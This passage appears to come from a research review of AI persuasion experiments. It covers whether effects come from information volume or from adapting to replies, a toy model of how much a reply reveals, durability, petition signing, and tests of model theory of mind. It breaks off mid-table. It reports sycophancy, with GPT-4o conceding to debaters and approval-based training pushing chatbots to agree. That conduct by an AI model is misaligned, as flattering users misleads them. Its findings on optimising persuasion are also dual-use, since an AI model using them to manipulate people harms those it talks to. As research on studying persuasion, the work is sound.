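Larger models probably don't explain why conversations were more persuasive in the Levers study either. Llama 3.1 8B had less than a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, yet its conversations shifted opinions by about 6 pp even without the reward model, compared with at most 4 pp for GPT-4 in the study by Argyle and colleagues. GPT-4o had less than twice GPT-4's estimated compute, which would add only about 0.4 pp at the Levers rate of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase.

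Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models may increase the persuasive effect of conversation more than that of static messages. Their comparison weakly supports this. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the effect of conversation rose from 10.1 to 10.5 pp, while the effect of static text fell from about 7.2 to 6.9 pp. These changes are small, and the mix of issues also changed between the two experiments. The newest model in any of these attitude comparisons is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and later models may be better at both writing static messages and holding conversations.

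## Separating adaptation from volume

When a conversation persuades people more than a 200-word text, at least two differences could explain it. The conversation contains more information, and the model can answer what the person writes. To find out which matters, an experiment has to change one and keep the other fixed. A persuader can deliver a lot of information or a little, and can answer replies or ignore them, which gives four possible combinations.

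None of the studies described so far tested all four, but each combination has a rough counterpart in an existing experiment.

| | Can answer replies | Cannot answer replies |
|---|---|---|
| More information | Unrestricted AI: about 37 claims, 13.9 pp | 15-item fact sheet: 1.0 to 1.4 points |
| Less information | AI held to human speed and length: about 12 claims, about 9.7 pp | 200-word message: about 7 pp |

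The left column comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the right column, the 200-word message comes from the Levers study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the fact sheet comes from the experiments on conspiracy theories about breaking news.

Subtracting one cell from another would give meaningless results. In the right column, for example, the text with more information appears about 6 points less persuasive, but only the 200-word message argued a case, and the fact sheet's readers already believed a conspiracy theory. The bottom row looks more reasonable, with a gap of 2.7 pp in favor of answering replies. But those two experiments used different models and mostly different issues, and the restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation (6.4 messages of 55 words), not 200.

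The fact sheet is also a poor example of high volume, since its 15 items are much closer to the restricted AI's 12 claims than to the unrestricted AI's 37. The top right cell is therefore almost empty, although it matters most for the volume view. If only the quantity of information matters, a text with 37 claims should persuade people as much as a chatbot that makes 37 claims.

### What cutting the volume shows

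The two cells on the left are the only pair from a single randomized experiment. Let E(v, r) be the persuasive effect at volume v, with r = 1 if the persuader can answer replies and r = 0 if it can't. The limit on the AI's speed and length measured

E(high, 1) − E(low, 1) = 4.2 pp

whereas the value of answering replies is

E(v, 1) − E(v, 0)

at whichever volume is of interest. The experiment had no condition with r = 0, so it shows that volume matters to a persuader who can answer, and it gives no estimate of what the answers are worth. The restricted AI lost two-thirds of its claims and kept about 70% of its effect. The remaining 9.7 pp could come from its 12 claims, from how well they fitted the person's replies, or from both.

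The limit also made persuadees wait between messages. According to the study, the unrestricted AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, part of the 4.2 pp comes from giving people time to think.

The result counts against a strong version of the adaptation view. If a person's replies showed the model which argument mattered to them, 12 claims would be enough. In the earlier illustration, a persuader whose claims each had a 40% chance of being the right one would almost certainly find it within 12 claims, and another 25 would add very little. But the actual model gained 4.2 percentage points when allowed its longer, faster messages. Either it used the replies much less precisely, or people also respond to the amount of evidence.

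Volume seems to have mattered less in the conspiracy experiments. According to a revised version of *Just the facts*, GPT-4 wrote 588 words per conversation when it had to be brief, compared with 1,226 in the standard chat, and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points in the brief chat and 10.9 in the standard one, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better for the brief chat. This is compatible with the experiment with the debaters, because the cut in claims was much smaller. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as it appeared to in that experiment, going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 should reduce the effect by about a third as much as going from 37 to 12. That is a loss of roughly 1.5 points, which is at the edge of the interval.

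When GPT-4 had to be brief, it mostly dropped rapport and kept evidence. When it could not use evidence, it built as much rapport as in the standard chat but made only 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In the revised analysis, belief fell by 3.8 points in the no-evidence chat, though the earlier summary reported no effect. Some of that drop may be drift, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that talked about unrelated subjects. The instructions for the no-evidence chat also banned reasoning, so GPT-4 had no good way to answer an objection, even one it had understood.

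### The yoked control and two cheaper designs

In a yoked control, a man in Bristol who also opposes live facial recognition would type his own replies but receive the messages the model had written to the woman in Leeds. The effect of adaptation is the average difference in persuasion, over many such random pairs, between people who receive messages written to them and people who receive messages written to someone else.

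The man may share some of the woman's objections, in which case her messages will suit him. This overlap is acceptable because it lets the experiment measure what a model gains by answering this particular person instead of a typical opponent of the same policy, which is the gain at issue in the adaptation view.

The harder problem is that some messages will make no sense to him, such as an apology about a brother he never mentioned. Researchers could have a second model remove such personal references. They could also pair people whose first objection is the same, although this gives the yoked group some of the responsiveness the experiment is meant to remove. Running the experiment both with and without this matching would be informative. If messages written for someone with the same objection worked as well as messages adapted to a person's own replies, a persuader would only need to recognize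 which common objection the person holds. People in the yoked group would probably also quit more often, so the analysis would have to include everyone assigned to it.

A search of preprints turned up no persuasion experiment that uses a yoked control with a language model.

A cheaper design replaces the second conversation with a long essay. Researchers could have a model write up the fact-checkable claims from one finished conversation, then give the essay to someone else. But people might not read it. An unrestricted conversation in the expert-humans study contained about 1,900 words from the AI (6.5 messages of 294 words), which takes eight minutes to read without a break. If the essay persuaded people less than the conversation did, boredom could be one reason. Essay readers also write nothing themselves, so the comparison would mix the effect of being answered with the effect of having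 to explain oneself.

The other simple design keeps the chat window but answers each reply with the next message on a fixed list, whatever the person wrote. This preserves the turn-taking and typing, and researchers can check every claim in advance. A script can be more coherent than a yoked conversation because the researchers can write each message to follow from the last. But it will never answer a direct question, and someone who asks two in a row will notice. Some of the script's disadvantage would then come from the person's irritation.

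### Experiments that come close

In the preprint *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who believed at least one of 16 myths about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Everyone explained why they believed the myth they had rated highest. One group then discussed it for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had their reasons from the start. A second group read a textbook-style passage on the same myth, roughly as long as a dialogue. A third chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

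| Group | Belief afterwards (0–100) | Reduction relative to the unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue about the myth | 50.7 | 36.6 points |
| Textbook passage | 61.5 | 26.8 points |
| Unrelated chat | 85.9 | none |

Adjusted for how strongly people believed the myth at the start, the passage's reduction in belief was 73% of the dialogue's. The dialogue's lead of 9.8 points was statistically significant (3.0 to 16.5). Because the passage was about as long as the conversation, this counts against the idea that length alone explains the difference.

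However, the passage was matched on length, not on claims. It explained the accurate science in the style of a textbook and addressed the myth only indirectly, whereas the model was told to challenge the myth. Everyone with the same myth read the same passage. The 9.8 points therefore combine the effects of a more direct argument, a better fit to the reasons people had written down, and answers to their later replies.

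Corbett and Tangen's results only weakly support their conclusion that the two formats converged over time. They base it on the gap no longer being significant after two months, but the dialogue's lead was still 8.1 points, compared with 9.8 originally and 12.2 after 10 days. The two-month estimate was less certain, with an interval from 1.1 points behind to 17.3 ahead, partly because fewer people were left in the study.

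The second experiment in *Just the facts* separates the effect of the reasons people give beforehand from the effect of their later replies, a test the 2024 conspiracy study lacked. All 903 participants first described their theory and evidence in the same two text boxes that study used. The researchers then assigned 336 of them to the usual three-round dialogue, this time with GPT-5.2, and 364 to read a single message in which the same model responded to their reasons. The other 203 had an unrelated chat.

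Belief fell by 14.6 points after the dialogue, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the unrelated chat. The single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Most of the effect on conspiracy belief therefore does not require a conversation, provided the model has the person's reasons. This is the most direct evidence against in-conversation adaptation as the main source of the chats' power.

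The dialogue added 2.8 points, and the interval (from 5.7 points in its favor to 0.1 against) just includes zero. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more. People were also more likely to abandon the dialogue (5.1%) than the single message (0.8%). When the researchers assumed that no one who left had changed their mind, the gap shrank to about 2.2 points.

Those few points could overstate or understate the effect of adaptation. The dialogue gave people three messages from the AI instead of one, so the extra content could account for the whole difference. But defending a theory in writing may make people more attached to it, and the model's answers would have to overcome that attachment before producing any measurable gain.

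The experiment had no generic message for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the tailoring contributed. Corbett and Tangen summarize some evidence on this from research on teachers. Dersch and colleagues (2022) found that refutation texts that addressed each teacher's earlier answers changed the teachers' understanding more than generic refutations did. Researchers had designed the responses in advance, so the texts could not react to anything the teachers thought of while reading.

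Human persuaders, who can make more or less use of what the other person says, also provide some evidence. The expert-humans study cites an experiment in which adding high-quality, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. In the study's own conversations, human persuaders reported relying mainly on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and reflective listening 71% of the time, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. Neither result settles whether adapting to replies makes persuaders more effective, because a canvasser can listen patiently and then make the argument they would have made anyway.

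### What personalization experiments can show

Far more experiments have tested personalization than adaptation, because personalization is easy to randomize. Researchers collect facts about every participant but give the model those facts for only some.

Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 pp (0.22 to 0.64) across three methods in the Levers study. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added the person's starting attitude and written reasons to the model's instructions. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which included those details and nine more, such as age, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. In the second and third, they gave the same information to the reward model that chose among candidate replies. No method added more than 1 pp in any experiment. The average gain from personalization was about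 a twentieth of the 9.4 pp effect of the average persuasive conversation in the study.

The benefit also depends on which facts the model has about a person. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot had no information about the people in one group. For the other three groups, it had their demographic details, how risky they thought such food was, or both. Attitudes and willingness to eat the food improved in all four groups, but every group talked to the chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the improvement the conversation caused.

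Of the three personalized chatbots, only the one with both kinds of information did better than the generic one, and mainly among people who already had a positive view of the risks. Personalization did little to persuade the people with the most objections. Effects that appear in only one of several versions, and mostly in one subgroup, often fail to replicate. The sample was young, and 94% of it had some college education. The earlier findings that Xi and colleagues review are just as mixed, and in one health study AI-written corrections strengthened the pseudoscientific beliefs they were meant to weaken.

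These small gains might seem to show that knowing the person hardly matters, and therefore that learning about them from their replies can't matter much either. The second step doesn't follow. In both studies, the model without a profile was still having a live conversation. In the Levers experiments, each turn began with the persuadee's message, so the model had something to work with before it made its first argument, and the average conversation gave it seven such messages. A profile therefore gave the model only a head start on information that it could collect for itself. Two very different situations would produce the same small gain:

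- Knowing a person's reasons does little for persuasion, so it makes no difference when the model learns them.
- Knowing them helps a lot, but the model without a profile learns them within a turn or two.

The first would be bad news for the adaptation view, and the second would be what it predicts.

Profiles also tend to miss the relevant facts. The woman in Leeds could give her age, her party and her trust in the police without giving the model any information about her brother. The Levers profile was better than most because it included people's own reasons, but it didn't include the objections that arise only during the conversation.

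Comparing how much a profile adds to static messages and to conversations would help to tell the two explanations apart. A model writing a static message can't discover the person's reasons if it doesn't already have them. If the reasons matter and the model can learn them through conversation, a profile should therefore improve static messages much more than conversations. If the reasons don't matter, it should add little to either. The Levers study personalized half of the messages in both formats, so it has the groups for this comparison, but the 0.43 pp average covers only the conversations.

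## How much a reply reveals

The small gain from personalization does not show how much a person's replies help a persuader. A toy example with invented numbers helps to work this out.

### A worked example with three reasons

Suppose everyone who opposes live facial recognition has one of three reasons. Half fear false matches, 30% dislike being watched, and 20% think it costs too much. The persuader can answer only one reason. Answering the person's own reason moves them 10 points, and answering a different one moves them 2, since the answer may still be a decent argument.

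A persuader who has no idea how common each reason is can only guess, and is right a third of the time:

1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 2 = 4.67 points

A persuader who knows the percentages always addresses false matches and expects a shift of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. Suppose the person then replies. People don't always state their real objection plainly, so assume the persuader identifies the right reason from the reply 80% of the time. The expected shift is now 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points. A perfectly clear reply would raise it to 10.

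For a persuader who already knows the percentages, the imperfect reply is worth 2.4 points. The general formula is

value of a reply = (A − B) × (q − p)

A is the shift from answering the right reason, and B is the shift from answering a wrong one. The persuader finds the right reason with probability q after reading the reply and p without it. Without a reply, the best guess is the most common reason, so p is the share of people who hold it. A reply adds little if most people share one objection, or if a good argument works about equally well on everyone. The formula assumes that the persuader should always act on the reply. In this example, that is true only when q is above about 56%, if misreadings are split evenly between the other two reasons. Below that, a persuader who thinks the reply is about cost does better to talk about false matches anyway.

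A persuader with unlimited space doesn't need the reply. A message that answers all three reasons includes the right answer for everybody and moves each person 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 points. The table shows how the value of a reply shrinks as the space grows.

| Room for | No reply | Reply read correctly 80% of the time | Perfect reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 6.0 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Two answers | 10.4 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
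| Three answers | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

If a persuader has room to address two reasons and no reply to read, it addresses the two most common ones. If it has a reply, it addresses the reason the reply suggests and the most common of the others.

The 14 points depend on the reader taking in all three answers. If each answer loses some force in a long message, giving all three still works better than choosing one based on the imperfect reply, as long as each keeps more than 60% of its force (8.4 / 14). But if the three answers must fit in the space of one, and each keeps only a third of its force, the total is 14 / 3 = 4.67 points, the same as guessing. So replies matter when attention or length is limited. In the expert-humans study, the AI limited to 55-word messages was closer to that situation than the one writing 294 words at a time.

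The example also suggests why asking questions first can backfire, as deep canvassing seems to have done in the Levers study. With two messages, a persuader who asks a question and then answers the reply expects 8.4 points. Answering the two most common reasons gives 10.4, and answering the most common reason, reading the response, and then choosing the second answer gives 11.4. People also reply to arguments, so a question is worth a message only if the reply reveals much more than a reply to an argument would.

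### What training can improve and what it can't

Training on other people's conversations could teach this persuader how common each reason is, which adds 1.33 points (from 4.67 to 6). It could also teach the persuader to read replies perfectly, which adds 1.6 points (from 8.4 to 10).

Better arguments also make a persuader more effective, but they can make replies either more or less valuable. If training raises the effect of the right answer from 10 points to 12, a persuader expects 7 points without a reply and 10 with one, so the reply is worth 3 points instead of 2.4. If training instead raises the effect of a wrong answer from 2 points to 4, the figures are 7 and 8.8, and the reply is worth only 1.8. Training therefore makes replies less valuable when it produces arguments that work on everyone.

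Only the person can reveal which of the three reasons they hold, either in a reply or in something they wrote beforehand. Without that information, a persuader with one answer and the original arguments can't expect more than 6 points, however many other people's conversations it has learned from. The reward model in the Levers study, which reads the conversation so far, could have gained in any of these ways.

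### The general form

In a real conversation, the person's belief changes as they read, and every turn brings another reply. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The person is in a hidden state *s*, meaning what they believe and why. The persuader sends a message *m* and sees a reply *r*, but never sees *s*. The best it can do is keep a probability for each possible state and update it after every reply:

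new probability of *s′* ∝ P(*r* | *s′*) × Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *m*) × old probability of *s*

The sum over every state *s* the person could have been in estimates where the message has probably moved them. The term before the sum weights each possibility by how likely someone in that state would be to write this reply. The persuader then chooses its next message based on how far it is expected to move the person and how useful their response is likely to be.

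In the three-reasons example, suppose the reply sounds like a complaint about cost. People who care about cost make up 20% of opponents and sound this way 80% of the time, which gives 0.16. People who fear false matches add 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and those who dislike being watched add 0.03. The probability that cost is the real reason rises from 20% to 0.16 / 0.24, or 67%, so a persuader who responds to the cost complaint will still address the wrong reason one time in three.

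A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but any persuader that adapts well needs a good sense of how messages change people's beliefs and what people write when they hold a given belief.

### Belief measured after every message

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured belief during the conversation, which the 2024 conspiracy experiments did not do. GPT-5 argued with American adults, usually over four turns, about propositions such as "Social media are making people stupid". Each participant first rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and GPT-5 argued for the proposition if the rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Participants rated their agreement again after each of GPT-5's messages.

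The researchers sorted 84 of these conversations by how belief had moved and found two groups. In one, 44 people finished about 4 points from where they started, while in the other, 40 people finished about 44 points closer to GPT-5's side. The average across both groups is about 23 points, but hardly anyone moved by that amount. Those who moved did so early, then drifted part of the way back and settled.

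The sorting method divides people into groups whether or not distinct types exist, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differ mainly in how far people moved overall. The early movement is more interesting because it is hard to explain by adaptation. The earlier a person moves, the fewer of their replies the model has read. Early movement also fits the result in *Just the facts*, where a single tailored message achieved most of the dialogue's effect.

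Moore and colleagues warn that asking the same question after every message may encourage people to settle on an answer, so the method could cause some of the levelling off. Still, researchers would need ratings like these, paired with what each person typed at the same moment, to estimate how accurately anyone can read a belief from a reply, which is q in the example.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated persuadee that works roughly like the general form. It holds hidden probabilities for the proposition and for three or four related beliefs. A language model splits each persuasive message into separate claims, the program adjusts the probabilities, and the model writes a reply that fits the new state. A language-model judge rated the simulated conversations about as human-like as real ones (81 against 80 out of 100), and gave an ordinary language model playing the same role 65.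 On a stricter test, which compared predictions with particular people's final beliefs, the simulators scored nearly the same.

The ordinary language model was also a poor stand-in for a person because it shifted more when the persuader merely repeated that the proposition was true or false than when GPT-5 argued the case. The version with explicit beliefs shifted less. A persuader that practises on an ordinary language model, as the one in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* did, may therefore learn the wrong things about how messages persuade people.

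### Where in a conversation the evidence appears

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for the point at which a transcript shows that someone has been persuaded. They used a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the internal numbers Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, produces as it reads a text. They trained the probe on about 100 persuasive and 100 unpersuasive dialogues written by GPT-4o, then applied it to conversations one turn at a time, so that each prediction used only the turns so far.

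In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the probe did best at the persuadee's messages around the midpoint (the 8th, 10th and 12th of about 20 messages), when people usually said whether they would give. The earlier messages were greetings and background. The predictions got worse after the midpoint, even though the probe had more text. In dialogues between two AI agents, the probe did badly until the last turn or two, because the simulated persuadee typically stayed sceptical and then gave in at the end.

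So most replies contain little evidence about the outcome, and some are misleading. In one conversation, the persuadee refused clearly and the probe's estimate fell sharply, then rose when the conversation closed with "Have a nice day!" In another, a request for clarification lowered the probe's estimate of how agreeable the person was, as if the question had been resistance. Asking the same Llama model directly produced a peak at almost the same turns, so the pattern probably comes from the conversations, not the probe.

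A larger model might not mistake a goodbye for agreement. The test data was also partly artificial, because the researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra unsuccessful conversations to balance it. Human and AI dialogues still differ clearly enough to matter to anyone who trains a system on AI dialogues alone, since the system would learn to expect a decision at the end.

### Voiced agreement and private choices

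The charity conversations also allow a direct comparison of what people said with what they did. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Afterwards, each person entered their donation privately.

Wang and colleagues annotated 300 conversations in detail. In these, 236 persuadees agreed to donate, but minutes later 88 of them gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said, and 7 gave more. The paper reports that 43% gave nothing and 11% gave less, but out of 236 the figures are 37% and 9%.

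A yes was therefore weak evidence that a person would give. About 63% of the people who had said yes gave something, compared with 54% of persuadees across all 1,017 conversations. Nearly four in five people in the annotated set said yes, so a yes did little to distinguish those who gave from those who didn't.

Politeness has this effect in general. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a persuader has addressed the commonest reason and has a 50% chance of having hit the right one. People whose reason it was write "fair point" 90% of the time, and people whose reason it wasn't write it 60% of the time out of courtesy. After a "fair point", the chance that the answer hit the mark is

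0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

so the persuader has learned very little. If the person objects instead, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. Objections are more informative than agreement because fewer people make them out of politeness.

People may be less polite to a machine. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness faded faster in conversations with AI than with humans, although a human-like avatar slowed the decline. If so, people who talk to a chatbot may have less reason to say yes just to be nice, and the donation figures could overstate the problem. But *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) reports that users of real chatbots said thank you more often as the conversation went on, typically in their last message, where a persuader might look for a sign of success.

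People can also disagree without saying so. After a persuasive conversation, participants in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) rated statements such as "I argued against my conversation partner's points in my head". A persuader that reads only the transcript can't see such arguments. Praise may also be misleading. One participant in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) rated a model's message as persuasive but ended up holding their original view more firmly. In that study, logical appeals changed people's stance 50% of the time, but people rated them as persuasive only 34% of the time.

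A friendly conversation is also a poor guide to whether someone has been persuaded. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) examined spoken conversations in which the model almost always flattered or accommodated the person. This behavior affected how people experienced the conversation but not whether their opinions changed.

Knowing more about the person improves prediction only up to a point. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 770 Italian adults talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, people rated how strongly they held their initial position and how much the conversation had changed their views. Their convictions stayed fairly stable over the four weeks.

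People's background, personality, trust in AI and engagement together accounted for 34% of the variation in reported opinion change and 26% of the variation in conviction. The study had no group that skipped the persuasive conversations, so its results don't support the "only" in its title. In the first three rounds, the platform also offered people ready-made challenges to the chatbot's claims, which may have helped them resist persuasion.

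### How much of the change lasts

Even a reply that perfectly conveys a person's current belief is weak evidence of what they will believe next month. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about two-fifths of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained after a month, so an effect of 10 percentage points would have shrunk to about 4.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, the team recontacted persuadees from its three attitude experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again 5 to 10 months (median 10) after their conversations.

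| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp but was still statistically significant. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new giving decision about 4.5 months later.

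The two follow-ups suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If it had kept shrinking at the rate of the first month in the Levers study, less than a thousandth of it would have remained after 10 months. But the models, issues and participants differed, so the comparison is rough. In the 2024 experiments, reductions in belief in conspiracy theories held up much better over two months, possibly because people hear fewer counterarguments about an obscure plot than about a current political issue.

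The expert-humans team argues that careless answers, or answers meant to please researchers, can't easily explain an effect that lasts months. That is fair for the 14% that remained, but courtesy could explain part of the 86% that vanished, since people may be a little polite when they give a rating minutes after a long conversation.

The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect over time as the humans did. If its speed had kept people from thinking, the team would have expected its effect to fade faster, because beliefs that people adopt without much thought tend not to last.

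These results don't show which persuadees kept their new views, or whether those people's replies differed from the others'. A persuader that learns from ratings taken right after the chat, as the Levers reward model did, also lacks this information, so it could learn to produce changes that disappear within weeks.

### Attitudes and action

Changing what people think also turned out to be a different task from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about five turns and seven minutes. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate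 website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition.

Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Its effect on support for the petition was much smaller, at 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

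The conditions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The two effects were almost uncorrelated across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment (r = 0.05) and across the eight strategies in the second (r = 0.18). The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Fisher transformation, are about −0.48 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderate correlation could still exist.

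The results for individual strategies are firmer, because the researchers assigned them at random to large groups. The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at raising support for the petition, as the Levers results would predict. But it was the worst of the eight strategies at getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from a small commitment raised it by 20.6. Attitudes tended to change more in conditions where people said they had learned more (r = 0.87), but signing did not increase with reported learning (r = −0.15).

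The instruction that raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, let the model combine all the techniques and choose among them during the conversation. Choosing this way may have helped, but so may having more techniques to use.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who replies "I already agree with this" therefore leaves a persuader little to do if the goal is to change opinions, but is the person most worth asking if the goal is to collect signatures.

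## Whether models use what replies reveal

A reply that shows a person's real objection helps only if it changes what the persuader writes next. The worked example assumed that it would. Language models can overlook a reply, but they can also overreact and give in to it.

### A debate in which the model moved more than the person

The study behind *Beyond One-Way Influence*, presented in 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, measured both sides of a debate. The researchers recruited 266 American adults through Prolific and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Participants rated their agreement and explained it. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups, all of which met the opposite view:

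- a static statement, which participants could check with a web search and had to think about for at least 10 minutes
- a debate of at least 10 minutes and five messages with GPT-4o, which had no information about them
- the same debate, but with the participant's background, personality, general opinions, starting rating and written reasons in GPT-4o's instructions.

Participants then rated the topic again. The researchers gave GPT-4o the conversation and had it rate its own agreement, to get a matching figure for the model. The table shows the average size of the change on a five-point scale.

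| Group | Change in people | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Static statement | 0.75 | none |
| Standard debate | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized debate | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Neither kind of debate moved people significantly more than the statement did. The estimated advantage over the statement was 0.12 steps for the standard debate (p = 0.48) and 0.18 steps for the personalized debate (p = 0.34).

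The paper concludes that people barely moved, but the data can't support much of a conclusion about format. The measure ignores direction, so a participant who hardened against the model counts the same as one who came round. There was also no group without persuasion, so some of the 0.75 may be ordinary wavering. And the study was small. A lead of 0.12 on a scale with four steps is 3% of the range, about the size of the conversation's lead over a text in the Levers study, and the standard error of 0.174 puts the 95% interval at roughly −0.22 to 0.46. (The three groups in the analysis add up to 249 people, although the paper gives 259.)

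The result for the model, GPT-4o, is much clearer. The person and the model started about 3.5 steps apart and ended about 1.7 apart. The model moved further than the person in 90 of the 166 debates, and the person moved further in 43. The model usually ended nearer to neutral without switching sides. Participants noticed the gap closing but greatly underestimated how much.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 label every turn by whether each side had shifted its stance since its previous message. Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the labels they checked. Shifts became rarer as the debates went on, by about 1.6 percentage points per turn for people and 1.1 for the model, and after turn 20 both sides mostly kept their stances. The shifts were therefore concentrated in the early turns, as in the study that measured belief after each of GPT-5's messages. But few people debate for 20 turns,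 and those who do may be unusually stubborn.

The paper describes personal stories as especially likely to move either side, but its figures for the model don't support this. GPT-4o shifted after 41% of the messages in which people reasoned step by step, 40% of those with a personal story and 40% of those with an emotional appeal. People shifted most often, 83% of the time, after GPT-4o asked them about real organizations or sources. That figure covers only the 73 participants whose opinion had changed by the end, so it is weak evidence of what would work on everyone else.

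In one example of the model's shifts, a participant who supported compulsory community service wrote that they would never have fallen in love with volunteering without the requirement. GPT-4o, which was arguing the opposite side, replied that the story showed how a requirement can spark a passion.

That reply is in-conversation adaptation, but toward the person's side of the argument. A model that yields is responding closely to what the person says, and a participant might well rate it highly for making them feel understood. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, which encourages the chatbots to agree with people, a tendency known as sycophancy. In a yoked control, such a model could be less persuasive with the person it talked to than with a stranger who received the same messages, because the stranger had not argued it into yielding.

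Conceding a point can also be a good tactic. GPT-4o produced its rating after reading a transcript full of its own concessions, so the rating can't show whether the model conceded as a tactic or gave up its position.

### Six turns in front of a model judge

Besides yielding, a model can waste a reply by settling on a picture of the person early and not revising it. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could persuade simulated clients. The language model DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients, each from a hidden profile that covered personality, background and speaking style. It also scored every conversation on nine-point scales for general quality, how well the arguments fitted the client, and their effect on the client. The debate topics came from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind.

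Conversations normally had three rounds, but Han and colleagues also ran six-turn debates with five of the models and had the judge score them after every turn. The stronger models' effect scores kept rising, while the weaker models levelled off sooner and sometimes repeated themselves. Scores for fitting the client stopped rising earlier than scores for effect, even though no model averaged above 5.6 out of 9 on fit in the ordinary debates. This suggests that the later gains came more from adding arguments than from understanding the client better.

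The judge and the client are both models, which limits what the scores can show about people. Han and colleagues tested the judge on random pairs of real Reddit conversations, one that earned a delta and one that didn't. It gave the successful conversation the higher effect score 96% of the time, but it could read the poster's own final message. When the researchers deleted that message and had the simulated client write it, the figure fell to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge is good at recognizing that someone has changed their mind, but the simulated client is much worse at predicting whether a real person would. In a separate check with five human volunteers and 50 conversations, the humans' effect scores correlated only moderately (0.45) with those of their simulated versions.

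Giving the persuader the client's full profile raised effect scores by 18% on average. With real people in the Levers study, the gain was only about 5%. A simulated client probably exaggerates the benefit, because its replies are based on that same profile.

### Arguing without asking

Moore and colleagues tested whether models ask for information they lack about a person they are trying to persuade. They used MindGames, a game they built to measure "planning theory of mind", the ability to work out what another person believes and wants and then act to change it.

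The persuader and the target discuss three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, and the target doesn't know four of them. The target at first prefers a different proposal from the persuader's. If it learned only two particular missing facts, it would switch to the persuader's choice, but the other two would move it to the third proposal. The persuader therefore loses if it tells the target everything. In the "revealed" version the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the "hidden" version it has to find out.

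The target in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) was at first a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always picked the best option on the facts it had. In the hidden version, 124 people beat OpenAI's o1-preview by 11 percentage points. People asked about everything they needed in around 40% of games, and no model did so in more than 23%.

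In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a later reasoning model. They then replaced the bot with people, some of whom played a role with assigned values while others chose according to their own. The table shows the share of games the persuader won.

| Target | Humans, hidden | o3, hidden | Humans, revealed | o3, revealed | o3's questions per hidden game |
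|---|---|---|---|---|---|
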